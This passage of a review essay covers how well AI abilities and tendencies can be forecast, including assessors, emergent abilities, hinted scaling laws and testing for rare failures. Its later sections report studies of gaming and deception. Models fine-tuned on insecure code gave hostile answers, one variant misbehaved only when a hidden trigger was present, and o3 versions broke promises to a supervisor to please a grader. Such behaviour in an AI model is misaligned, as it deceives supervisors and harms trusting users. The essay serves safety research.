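Lexin Zhou, José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, based mainly in Valencia and Cambridge, accept that nobody can predict everything an AI system does. In *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*, they propose forecasting validity, which means whether the result will be good by whatever measure of quality and safety people choose. A passenger, for example, needs to know whether a self-driving car will arrive safely but doesn't need to know when it will brake. An assessor, a second model that learns from the first one's past successes and failures, estimates the chance of success on a new task before the first model attempts it.

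This can account for harmful ways of reaching a goal, but only if people include them in the measure of success. The researchers give the example of a passenger who has just eaten a heavy dinner and asks for the shortest way home. A winding road would get him there safely but make him sick. An assessor that has learned only from safe arrivals would count the trip as a success.

The paper's example of six cars showed that an unreliable system can be predictable. A program that sends customer complaints to one of five departments is a more extreme case. If it always picks a wrong department, it is useless but perfectly predictable. If it picks at random, it is right 20% of the time, and the paper gives its predictability as 0.20 too. This looks like a slip, because a forecaster who always said "wrong" would be correct 80% of the time. But she would not know which complaints would go to the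 right department, which is what a user needs to know.

Early evidence on whether people could know this about language models was discouraging. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, the newest from 2023. The tasks were addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and reformatting information, each with 15 phrasings. The study also surveyed people about how hard the questions seemed, and used their responses to place every question on a difficulty scale from 0 to 100.

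The models got more answers wrong as the questions got harder for people, so human judgement of difficulty was a useful guide. But larger models trained to follow instructions improved mainly on the harder questions and still failed some very easy ones. No LLaMA model reached 60% even at the easiest level. The only real exception was GPT-4, which was almost perfect on the easy science questions. The newer models also declined to answer much less often. They gave plausible wrong answers instead, which people checking them frequently accepted as correct.

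Those results are dated, because Zhou and colleagues left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, as today's leading models do. Among later work, *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* found near-perfect accuracy, with the remaining errors concentrated in questions on probabilistic reasoning and on science that is still changing, a pattern users can plan for. *Beyond accuracy*, which tested twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, with three runs each, is less reassuring. Several models made no errors on the runs they finished but failed completely on another run.

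### Predicting success from the demands of a task

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) showed in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that an assessor can do fairly well on individual questions. They wrote 18 rubrics, each rating how much a question demands of one ability or kind of knowledge, such as logical reasoning, natural science, or working out what other people believe. Ratings run from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and on a sample its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

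They ran 15 models on all the questions. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets half the questions right, counting only questions whose other demands are no higher. Llama-3.1-405B, for instance, scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science. Unlike a percentage score, this number should stay about the same if somebody adds harder questions. For each model they also trained an assessor whose only inputs were the question's 18 ratings and a figure for how hard the answer was to guess.

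An assessor's score is how often it gives a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasting scores 1. The average score was 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks the assessor had never seen, and 0.75 on whole benchmarks it had never seen. A rival assessor, a language model that the researchers had trained on the text of the questions, matched it on familiar tasks but dropped to 0.69 on unseen benchmarks. The first assessor's probabilities were also close to the real success rates, with an average error of about one percentage point on familiar tasks and four on unseen benchmarks.

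Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an account of the version since published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting success on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. For comparison, GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly in the 2025 version, so always predicting success would have been 71% accurate.

This is good evidence that much of the apparent unpredictability of language models came from poor prediction methods. It is weaker evidence about systems that surpass their makers. The assessor for OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the study, scored 0.85 on familiar tasks but 0.71 on unseen benchmarks, while the one for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues think that assessors do worse on unseen benchmarks mainly because their training questions cover too few combinations of demands. They add that the study had too few questions hard enough to challenge the best models.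 Harder questions will be difficult to supply, because somebody has to rate the demands of questions that are too hard for people and check the system's answers. The researchers propose to extend the scales upwards in stages, because they expect a single rubric from 0 to 10 to be too much for even the best human or machine raters.

The assessors also predict only whether an answer to a written question is correct, not whether an agent will break a rule while reaching a correct answer, though the researchers suggest adding scales for tendencies that affect safety.

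### Systems that are ahead in some fields and behind in others

Yampolskiy's proof is about a system that is smarter than any person in every field. Present systems are better than people in some fields and worse in others, so the argument has to be applied field by field. Chess programs beat every human player but can do nothing else. Language models exceed most specialists at some tasks and make mistakes at others that a careful teenager would avoid. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on a more demanding one. Where a system is better than its developers, they should expect it to find some solutions they would not have thought of.

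Many of the surprises in today's systems have nothing to do with superior capability. Zhou and colleagues mention models that could add 50-digit numbers but failed when a user typed "Add 3913 and 92", and sometimes succeeded when the user typed "3913 + 92 =". Anyone can work out that the answer is 4,005, but people failed to predict this weakness, and no proof about superior minds explains why. Yudkowsky notes that a system can also surprise us while being less competent overall, if it searches among options that people find hard to handle, and he thinks that most anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour fit this description.

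An agent can also be more capable than its makers in some ways and less capable in others. Suppose it knows more ways into a computer network than its developer does, but is poor at judging whether it has permission to use them. The developer probably can't predict which way in it will find. But she could foresee that it might enter without permission, because she can test whether it respects access restrictions without being as good at hacking as it is.

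## Can a larger model's abilities be forecast before it is trained?

The assessors that Zhou and colleagues trained learn from a model's past answers, so nobody can use them on a model that doesn't exist yet. Someone deciding whether to train a larger model has only smaller ones to measure. A forecast at this stage would be especially useful for dangerous abilities, because there is not yet a model to steal or misuse. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about whether such forecasts are possible.

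### Abilities that seem to come from nowhere

The usual definition of an emergent ability comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), who collected dozens of examples in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. As models get larger, scores on tasks that test such an ability stay at the level of guessing and then rise sharply. GPT-3 models began to solve short arithmetic problems at 13 billion parameters, but Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion, so the task alone doesn't determine the size needed. Wei and colleagues thought that better training data could lower it.

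Another of their examples is a test called Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected that the model's basic design was to blame and suggested trying a different one. Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, later scored well above chance without that change, so the basic design was not the obstacle that GPT-3's developers had suspected.

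All this shows only that forecasting by extending the line of scores fails. Wei and colleagues also tried an obvious alternative. For six of the tasks, they measured the loss on the correct answers and found that it improved steadily, even in models whose scores were still close to guessing. But the loss didn't predict the model size at which the scores would start to rise.

### Credit only for perfect answers

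In 2023 the Stanford computer scientists Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo took the point about scores much further in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* Suppose the right answer to a question is ten tokens long, and a model gets credit only if all ten are right. If it gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10. Here is what happens to four models of increasing size.

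| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 | 3 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |

Accuracy per token rises by 20 percentage points from the first model to the second, and by another 20 from the second to the third. The score barely changes in the first step but rises from 3% to 35% in the second. Counting wrong tokens instead shows two equal steps. The size of the test also matters, because with only 100 questions the smallest model would most likely score zero and be indistinguishable from a model that had learned nothing.

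(Tokens aren't really independent. A model that forgets to carry a digit may get the next one wrong too. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this, but think the formula is close enough to reproduce the published graphs.)

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score the models. When the researchers counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, GPT-3's progress at arithmetic looked gradual. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two kinds of score. One gives credit only for an exact match. The other gives full credit on a multiple-choice question if the model rates the right option highest, and no credit otherwise. The researchers also produced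 jumps on purpose by choosing harsh scores for networks that process images.

Schaeffer overstated the case when he told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, point out that counting wrong digits is an odd way to judge arithmetic. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 has only one digit wrong, though it is out by 7,000. They also note that some jumps remain under a continuous score. Du and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and scored them on the probability they gave to the right option, and performance on two broad exams still rose abruptly.

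The all-or-nothing score is often the one people care about. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, and a hacker who completes only nine of the ten steps needed to break into a system has not gained access.

A smooth curve drawn afterwards also isn't a forecast. To predict the score on ten-token answers, a forecaster has to predict how often the larger model will get each token right on that task, and small errors compound. If she expects 0.95 and the truth is 0.90, she forecasts a score of 60% and the model gets 35%. Longer answers are even more sensitive to such errors. For an answer of 100 tokens, lowering the per-token accuracy from 0.99 to 0.98 lowers the score from 37% to 13%. So Schaeffer and colleagues gave a good reason to think that forecasts might be possible, but they didn't forecast the abilities of an untrained model.

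### Tasks that follow no simple curve

If harsh scoring were the only cause of unpredictability, most scores should follow a simple curve when plotted against loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tested this prediction in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, using published results on 46 tasks. Only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably. On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, went up and down, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then rose sharply.

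Small changes in the experiment could also change the pattern. Two teams trained models on the same collection of web text, but only one team's models followed a clean curve on a test of common-sense questions. The teams had used different prompts and numbers of answer options, among other things. Changing the text used to measure the loss could even reverse which of two training datasets seemed to help models learn a task sooner.

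The 61% figure doesn't measure how many abilities are unpredictable, because the 28 include scores that fall steadily, which may be as easy to extrapolate as scores that rise. Some of the missing trends may also come from poor experiments. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one team found no trend only because its models were too similar in loss, and the trend appeared in the other team's wider range. Lourie and colleagues say their finding is about current practice and expect that better techniques might overcome some of the difficulties. They did show that a forecaster can't assume a clean curve for a new task.

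### The same recipe with different results

Some of the irregularity is real, and part of that comes from chance. The random seed, a number the developer picks, determines the model's starting parameters and usually the order of the training text. Researchers usually train one model of each size, so they can't see how much the results depend on the seed.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers with up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into one group that could add the longer numbers and another that mostly failed, though they differed only in their random seeds. As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose fairly gradually, while the most common result jumped from failure to success. Anyone who trained only one model per size could therefore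 have seen either sudden or gradual improvement, depending on chance.

The two groups still appeared when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of correct answers, so harsh scoring did not create them. The smallest models never succeeded, and the only abrupt change was the appearance of highly successful models at three layers. This happened well before most models could do the task.

Training hundreds of large models is too expensive, so for a more realistic test the researchers took an existing model with half a billion parameters, replaced part of it with random numbers, and trained it further on news articles and exam questions. They did this 80 times with different seeds. One group of copies scored around 0% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and another group scored 25% or more. When they did the same with a model three times larger, every copy scored about 25% or more. However,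 guessing is enough to score 25%, and the failing copies mostly failed because they didn't reply with one of the options. Replying with an option is a fairly modest ability, and the result may not carry over to a frontier model trained from scratch.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside the models. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had begun to repeat. At the smaller sizes, some runs learned to do this and others never did. At the two largest sizes, all ten runs learned it, and larger models tended to learn it earlier in training.

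To continue the sequence, a model has to find where the same numbers appeared before and copy what came next. Language models do this with attention heads, components that set how much weight each earlier token gets in the next prediction. A useful head for this task puts nearly all the weight on one or two tokens out of many, which is called a sparse pattern. Until a head has roughly the right pattern, it helps the model little, so training can go on for a long time with no visible progress and then succeed quickly. When it succeeds depends on the random starting values of the model's parameters.

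Baherwani and colleagues tested this explanation on a copy of a model saved just before it learned a task. They made its most important attention heads use the attention patterns from the next saved copy, and this change alone gave the earlier copy most of the missing ability. So for these small tasks we have a good explanation of why the ability appears abruptly, why its timing is random and why larger models learn it more reliably. Nobody has shown that a complicated ability, such as writing a working exploit, depends on chance to the same degree. It probably relies on many such patterns, so the effects of chance may partly average out.

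### Forecasting a chance

Randomness of this kind limits what a forecaster can say about one training run, but she can still forecast probabilities. Suppose 10% of models of one size succeed at a task, and 30% of models of the next size up do. She might extrapolate that 60% of models at a still larger size will succeed. If successful models score about 80% and failed ones about 5%, she should expect an average of 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 5 = 50%. Hardly any model would score 50%, so it's better to report the chance of success and the likely score of a successful model separately.

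The work of Zhao and colleagues suggests that small models can give early warning of an ability. A few lucky models succeed at sizes where most fail, so a developer who trains many small models and looks for rare successes can learn that the ability is within reach before the typical model has it. This requires many runs, because a small number gives only a rough estimate of the success rate. If seven out of ten runs succeed, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

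A rough probability may be a good enough forecast for a dangerous ability. A developer who believes her next model has a 30% chance of being able to design a pathogen has foreseen the danger, even if the model turns out to lack the ability.

### Predicting scores from loss

The simplest way to forecast a score is to fit a curve to the scores of small models and extend it. This can be very inaccurate when the small models score near zero, because very different curves fit those scores about equally well. In one test with Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, a curve fitted to the scores of the two smallest models predicted that the version with 32 billion parameters would score nearly 100% on a mathematics competition, but it scored 12%.

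Many researchers therefore start by forecasting the larger model's loss, which is easier to predict than its score. They use a scaling law to predict the loss from the model's computing power, then use models they have already tested to work out what score goes with that loss. Berti and colleagues describe a version by Chen and colleagues that predicted scores for models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters with relative errors of 5% and 10%. If the true score were 60%, a relative error of 10% would be six percentage points.

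The second step works only if loss is a good guide to ability. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on a strong version of this idea, which they credit to Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2025). On this view, two models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size, design or training settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues add that this holds even when those abilities are hard to know in advance.

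If the finding is right, developers can use one model's test results to predict what another model with the same loss will be able to do, as long as both learned from the same data. The finding doesn't by itself let them predict abilities at lower losses. Suppose they have tested a model with a loss of 1.97, but nobody has ever trained one on that data to a loss of 1.89. They can predict the abilities of other models at 1.97, but they know only that models at 1.89 will be alike, not what those models will be able to do.

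The correspondence between loss and ability also can't hold exactly for every ability. The 80 altered copies that Zhao and colleagues trained on the same data had training losses in a single smooth cluster, but their exam scores formed two clusters. One possible explanation is that loss determines the average over many abilities quite well, but luck has a large effect on a single ability near the point where models begin to acquire it. *Small-Scale Experiments* assumes the correspondence and doesn't test it on cases like these.

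The paper's own experiments cover the first step, and they show that even forecasting loss takes care. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on larger ones with up to 268 million. Small models were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each training step. When the researchers tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they couldn't see a scaling law. They needed 256 to get an accurate one. A team that stopped at 16 might have concluded that the loss was unpredictable.

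### Finding progress that a zero conceals

Researchers can also look for signs of progress in models that still fail the test. One method is to let a small model try each problem many times. If it succeeds once in 100,000 attempts and a slightly larger model succeeds once in 10,000, researchers can extend the trend to predict how often a still larger model will succeed. Hu and colleagues proposed this method in 2023 but, as Berti and colleagues note, tested it only on models with up to 2.4 billion parameters. It also requires about ten times as many attempts when success is ten times rarer.

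In 2024 Snell and colleagues used finetuning, or further training on examples of one task, to predict the size at which models start to succeed at that task without it. Small models that fail a task often succeed after finetuning on enough examples, so finetuning lowers the size at which success begins. They finetuned models on different numbers of examples, measured how far this size shifted, and estimated what it would be with no examples. In the best cases, they could forecast success using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it. That isn't far ahead, given that the largest GPT-3 model used more than ten times the training compute of the 13-billion-parameter version.

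Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, give the model an expert's solution instead of having it write its own. They record the probability the model assigns to each token of that solution. A model that couldn't have produced the crucial step may still assign it a high probability given the preceding steps. The researchers use these records to compute 80 measures, some of which give more weight to rare words or to points where the model's predictions were uncertain.

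A combination of these measures ranked 18 reasoning models on tests that the researchers had not used to choose the combination. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.81, where 1 is perfect, against 0.36 for ordinary loss. In another experiment, very small models helped to predict which of 25 collections of text would produce the best billion-parameter model, using about a ten-thousandth of the computation of the usual method. Such rankings help a developer choose how to train a model, but they don't show whether the best model will score 20% or 80%, which someone worried about a dangerous ability needs to know.

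### Giving small models hints

The most accurate long-range forecasts so far come from *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues at Stanford, 2026), which uses a four-step method.

1. Choose a test for which every problem has a worked solution.
2. Give small models the problems with hints of different strengths. A hint can be the first part of the solution, or the whole solution with some of the words blanked out. Alternatively, a stronger "teacher" model can influence each token that the small model writes.
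3. Fit one formula to all the scores, with computing power and hint strength as its inputs.
4. Put the larger model's computing power into the formula and set the hint to zero.

Without its extra terms for the lowest and highest possible scores, the formula is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(uC + vH + w))

C is the power of ten in the training compute, so C = 20 means 10^20 arithmetic operations. H is the strength of the hint, and u, v and w are numbers the researchers fit to the data. The important assumption is that a hint and extra compute affect the score in the same way, so one can replace the other.

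For example, with the invented values u = 2, v = 6 and w = −47, a model with C = 19 and no hint scores about 0.01%, and one with C = 20 scores about 0.1%. An ordinary test would show zero for both. With a full hint (H = 1), they score 5% and 27%, and the difference gives u. Comparing one model's scores with weaker and stronger hints gives v. A full hint helps as much as raising C by v/u = 3, a thousandfold increase in compute, so a model with C = 23 and no hint should match the 27% of the model with C = 20 and a full hint.

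In the real experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues tested a series of models called Delphi on school mathematics problems. They fitted the formula to models trained with at most 10^20 operations and forecast the score of one trained with 10^23, a thousand times as much. The forecast was within 3 percentage points of the true score, 25.9%. The ordinary curve's forecast was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low when the curve was fitted to models trained with up to 10^22 operations.

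They repeated this with nine different sets of small models. The average error was 3.3 points. The largest was 6.6 points, and it occurred when the small models had only 0.03% of the final compute. These figures depended on training several models with different seeds for most model sizes and averaging their scores. With a single seed at each size, the average error rose to 10.2 points, as we should expect if part of each small model's score is luck.

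For other models, including the Qwen family, their main results come from the two kinds of written hint. They also tried teacher models for these models, but the forecasts were poor. With written hints, the forecast for the Qwen2.5 model that scored 12% was off by 3 points, compared with 88 for the ordinary curve. Across all the models and tests, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

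One reason for caution is that all the large models already existed, and the researchers chose their formula after seeing how scores behaved across the whole range of models. Another is that their main results leave out families in which every model scored zero without hints, on the grounds that these are trivial to predict. That is true only in hindsight, because a forecaster who doesn't yet know that the large model will fail could still predict a success. It would be useful to know how often the method makes this mistake.

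### Training by reward, and forecasts during training

The scaling law covers only the initial training, so *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) looks at thousands of finished models, each with its own further training. For each amount of initial compute, it estimates a score that 98% of the models stay below, which is roughly the best anyone can get from that much compute with the techniques of the time. At 10^24 operations, the estimate is 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems.

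Zhang and colleagues then checked whether the line fitted to one period's models also held for models from the next few months. It held on four of the six tests, where the share of new models below the line stayed within two percentage points of 98%. This check can't detect a line that is too high, because a line above every model would have 100% of them below it, only two points off. But they also used a measure that penalises the line for being too far from the scores, and that was stable on the same tests. In mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the line because developers had found better ways to train them.

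The comparison between old and new models covered only the same range of compute, so it is evidence about how long a forecast lasts, not how well it extends to larger models. The mathematics result is a reason for caution about both, because a developer who knows exactly how much compute the next model will use can still underestimate its abilities if someone invents a better training technique in the meantime.

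Forecasting gets easier once training has begun. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on the histories of earlier training runs. After watching the first 20% of a new run, it predicted the model's scores on 66 tasks over the remaining 80% with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. The usual curve had an error of 3.56, even though the researchers gave it the true future loss. On MMLU, the network was off by 2.0 points, but always guessing the average from earlier runs would have been off by only 3.9, because all of these models did poorly and their scores varied little. Patel and colleagues made a similar forecast with their measures, and roughly halved the error of other methods over an 18-fold increase in compute.

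A forecast like this comes too late to inform the decision to start training, but a developer who foresees a dangerous ability can still stop the run with most of the money unspent.

### How far ahead, and for which abilities

People can best forecast abilities that they can measure with a fixed set of problems with known solutions, such as school mathematics. For these, a forecaster with good small-scale experiments can predict the scores of models that use up to a thousand times more compute, with an expected error of about three to seven percentage points. Over a wider mix of models and tests, the typical error is four or five points. When the small models score near zero and the forecaster doesn't use hints or something similar, an error of 20 points is normal and the forecast may be worthless.

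Even the thousandfold forecast was for a model trained with far less compute than today's largest models. The largest Delphi model used about a third of the training compute that Wei and colleagues list for GPT-3, which dates from 2020. Nobody outside the leading companies has the series of small models needed to check whether forecasts for the largest models would have the same errors. All these methods also forecast scores on existing tests, so they cannot forecast an ability that no one has thought to measure in the small models.

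Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview falls between these cases. In April 2026 the company said that it had not specifically trained the model to find and exploit security flaws, and that this ability had come from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. The lack of specific training does not show that the ability was unpredictable. Finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it both depend on understanding code, so anyone who expected the model to be much better at programming should also have expected it to be better at hacking.

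It is harder to forecast how much better a larger model will be. A hacking test is a long task in which one mistake can make the whole attempt fail, so scores can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly, as with the ten-token answers. The test is also expensive to repeat. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that each attempt by a frontier model at a simulated network attack, in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, costs $3,000 to $5,000. They suggest giving a model the first part of a successful attack as a hint and having it finish the rest. A developer could then measure progress in small models that would never break in on their own, but the researchers haven't yet tried this.

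## Can harmful tendencies and rare failures be found before release?

A developer may correctly forecast that its next model will be able to break into computer networks, but still not know whether the model will do so without being asked. That depends on the model's tendencies, which developers shape mostly through training done after the initial training. A 2025 experiment showed that researchers could badly misjudge the effects of even a small amount of this later training.

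### Insecure code and hostile answers

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model about subjects other than code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile, deceptive or harmful. For example, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave people dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the same questions.

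Flawed code alone doesn't produce the effect. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), it did not appear when the training examples contained secure code or presented insecure code as educational. The effect apparently depended on what the examples implied about the assistant. In the original set, the assistant was quietly harming someone who trusted it.

Before publishing, Betley's team showed other researchers a long list of possible results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. Asking beforehand gives better evidence of surprise than asking afterwards, when a result tends to look obvious. But as with three-digit addition, their surprise doesn't show that the results were impossible to predict.

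An explanation followed within months in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Wang and colleagues at OpenAI. A model learns from its initial training text to imitate many sorts of people, including villains. The researchers found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that was strongest on text from morally dubious characters. Training on bad answers strengthened the pattern. Artificially boosting it made the model misbehave more, and suppressing it made the model misbehave less. In some experiments the pattern grew stronger before tests showed any misbehaviour, so it could serve as an early warning. Training on a few hundred good examples was enough to reverse the misbehaviour.

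Researchers can now deliberately produce emergent misalignment, in which training a model on bad advice about one subject leads it to give misaligned answers on others. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one trained on bad advice about medicine, one on finance and one on sport. Each model answered 168 questions on other subjects eight times, and 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the answers, respectively, were misaligned. The paper also used ten pairs of fixed answers, one bad and one good, to measure whether training had made the bad answer more probable relative to the good one. It had for nine of the ten pairs in every model, even though all the fixed answers came from the medical model. This suggests that the three kinds of training push a model in a similar direction. If so, a check that developers design for one may also catch the others.

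Whether a harmful tendency can be foreseen depends on when someone tries to predict it, as well as on how much effort they make. In 2024 hardly anyone would have predicted that training a model on a few thousand insecure programs could make it hostile, but anyone who trains a model on harmful examples today should expect something similar. Researchers' knowledge is still rough, though: developers can now expect to find hostility after such training, but researchers had to measure the three rates to find out that harmful examples about finance would produce more of it than examples about sport.

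The tendency was much easier to detect than to predict. If a model gives a misaligned answer 20% of the time, the chance that 20 independent answers all look fine is 0.8^20, about 1%. A developer who spent ten minutes asking the new model about something other than code would almost certainly have noticed. But Betley and colleagues also trained a version that misbehaved only when a particular marker appeared in the request, and it would have looked safe in any number of tests without the marker.

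### Pleasing the grader

Some tendencies don't show up in ordinary tests. A model trained with rewards could learn to do what its developers want, or it could learn to do whatever its automatic grader rewards, which researchers call reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, changed what a model had learned about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed. They made two copies of the model and trained them on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described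 a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who prefer finishing the task. Both copies then did programming work that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

The researchers did this with versions of o3, an OpenAI model, saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training, and the late version's honesty depended largely on what it had learned about the grader.

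The method gives the leaders an opinion too, because a model may otherwise infer what they want from what it learns about others. In early trials, the researchers took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leaders and taught it only that European law favoured a certain style of code. The model reasoned that the leaders would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns only what the grader likes might adopt it because it infers that users like the same thing. If the grader and the leaders want opposite things, the model can't please both. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models to please the grader, the users and the leaders respectively. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trained to please every time.

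Measurements taken during training could support a forecast of how the finished model will behave. Across 14 programming tests, versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader on average as training continued, though the strength of the trend varied from test to test. Someone who had measured this halfway through training could have guessed that the trend would continue in the finished model, much as Ganguli and colleagues could have extrapolated the rise in rude language.

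It is unclear how far the trend applies to other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026), vigji tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training by reward, and didn't find the effect. This was a small project for a training course, so it may have missed something, but it is a reason not to assume that all training by reward makes models seek reward.

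### Which habits spread during training

A theory of when reward-seeking appears would be more useful than a list of models that have it. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for such a theory, describing the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training by reward. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many kinds of task, such as reward-seeking.

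A simplified case shows why. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at one kind of task, and two habits help equally: a trick that works only on that task, and working out what the grader checks for. Each rewarded attempt strengthens whichever habit the model used, so if the trick was more common at the start, it will probably stay ahead. If the 1,000 attempts are instead spread evenly across 100 kinds of task, each with its own trick, then each trick can help in only ten attempts, but working out what the grader checks for can help in all 1,000. The general habit can therefore overtake the tricks even if it was rarer at the start.

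*Physics of RL* reports the same result in a toy mathematical model. However rare reward-seeking is at the start, enough variety in training makes it dominant by the end. The variety needed forms a nearly straight line when plotted against the starting rate on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in the starting rate multiplies the variety needed by roughly the same factor. Large models may not follow such a neat rule, because their behaviour would also depend on things the toy model leaves out, such as how often graders can be fooled.

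Companies are greatly expanding training by reward, and Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase as a result. If they are right, scaling is linked to harmful tendencies in a way that Rice's theorem couldn't show. But the link also makes reward-seeking more foreseeable, since a developer who plans to train on many more kinds of task knows to look for it.

It is also hard to predict the effect of training meant to improve behaviour. Lindsey, who leads the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Betley's experiment had the opposite problem, because training a model on code affected its behaviour on unrelated subjects. A developer therefore can't assume that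 a model trained to be honest with customers will be honest with a supervisor, or that training on a narrow task will have only narrow effects. Finding out requires testing the finished model in situations unlike those in its training.

### What a run of clean tests rules out

Suppose the developer does this 10,000 times and the model never misbehaves. The number of failures is zero, but the failure rate may not be. If the true rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is

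(1 − p)^n

The highest failure rate p still reasonably compatible with n clean tests is the one that makes the chance of a clean record, (1 − p)^n, equal to 0.05. For small p, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), so pn must be about −ln 0.05, or 2.996, and the limit is about 3/n. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one in 20 sets of n tests would come out clean, which is what it means to put the limit at 95% confidence.

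If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, is about 3 in 10,000. A popular assistant could answer 100 million requests in a short time, and at that rate it would fail 30,000 times. To lower the limit to 1 in 100 million, the developer would need 300 million tests without a failure. At one cent each to run and check, these would cost $3 million, and testing an agent on tasks that last for hours would cost far more per test.

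The limit is the highest failure rate that the tests don't rule out, not an estimate of the true rate, which might be zero. The limit can also be too low if the tests aren't independent. Ten thousand rewordings of one request are not 10,000 independent tests, because a model that handles one rewording well will usually handle the others well. The tests also have to resemble the way people will use the model. If users start giving it a kind of task that the tests left out, the limit from the 3/n rule doesn't apply to that kind of task.

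### Extrapolating to the worst request

The rule treats every test as a pass or fail, even though two requests that both pass may have very different chances of going wrong. A model chooses its words partly at random, so it might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the chance that a given request produces the bad behaviour its elicitation probability. They can estimate it by sending the same request many times. If the behaviour is writing one particular harmful sentence, they can also calculate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to each token, without waiting for the model to write the sentence.

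Most of the danger usually comes from a few requests with unusually high elicitation probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that the level these reach rises in a regular way as the number of requests grows. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that one request in n exceeds, then

−log Q(n) = C / n^k

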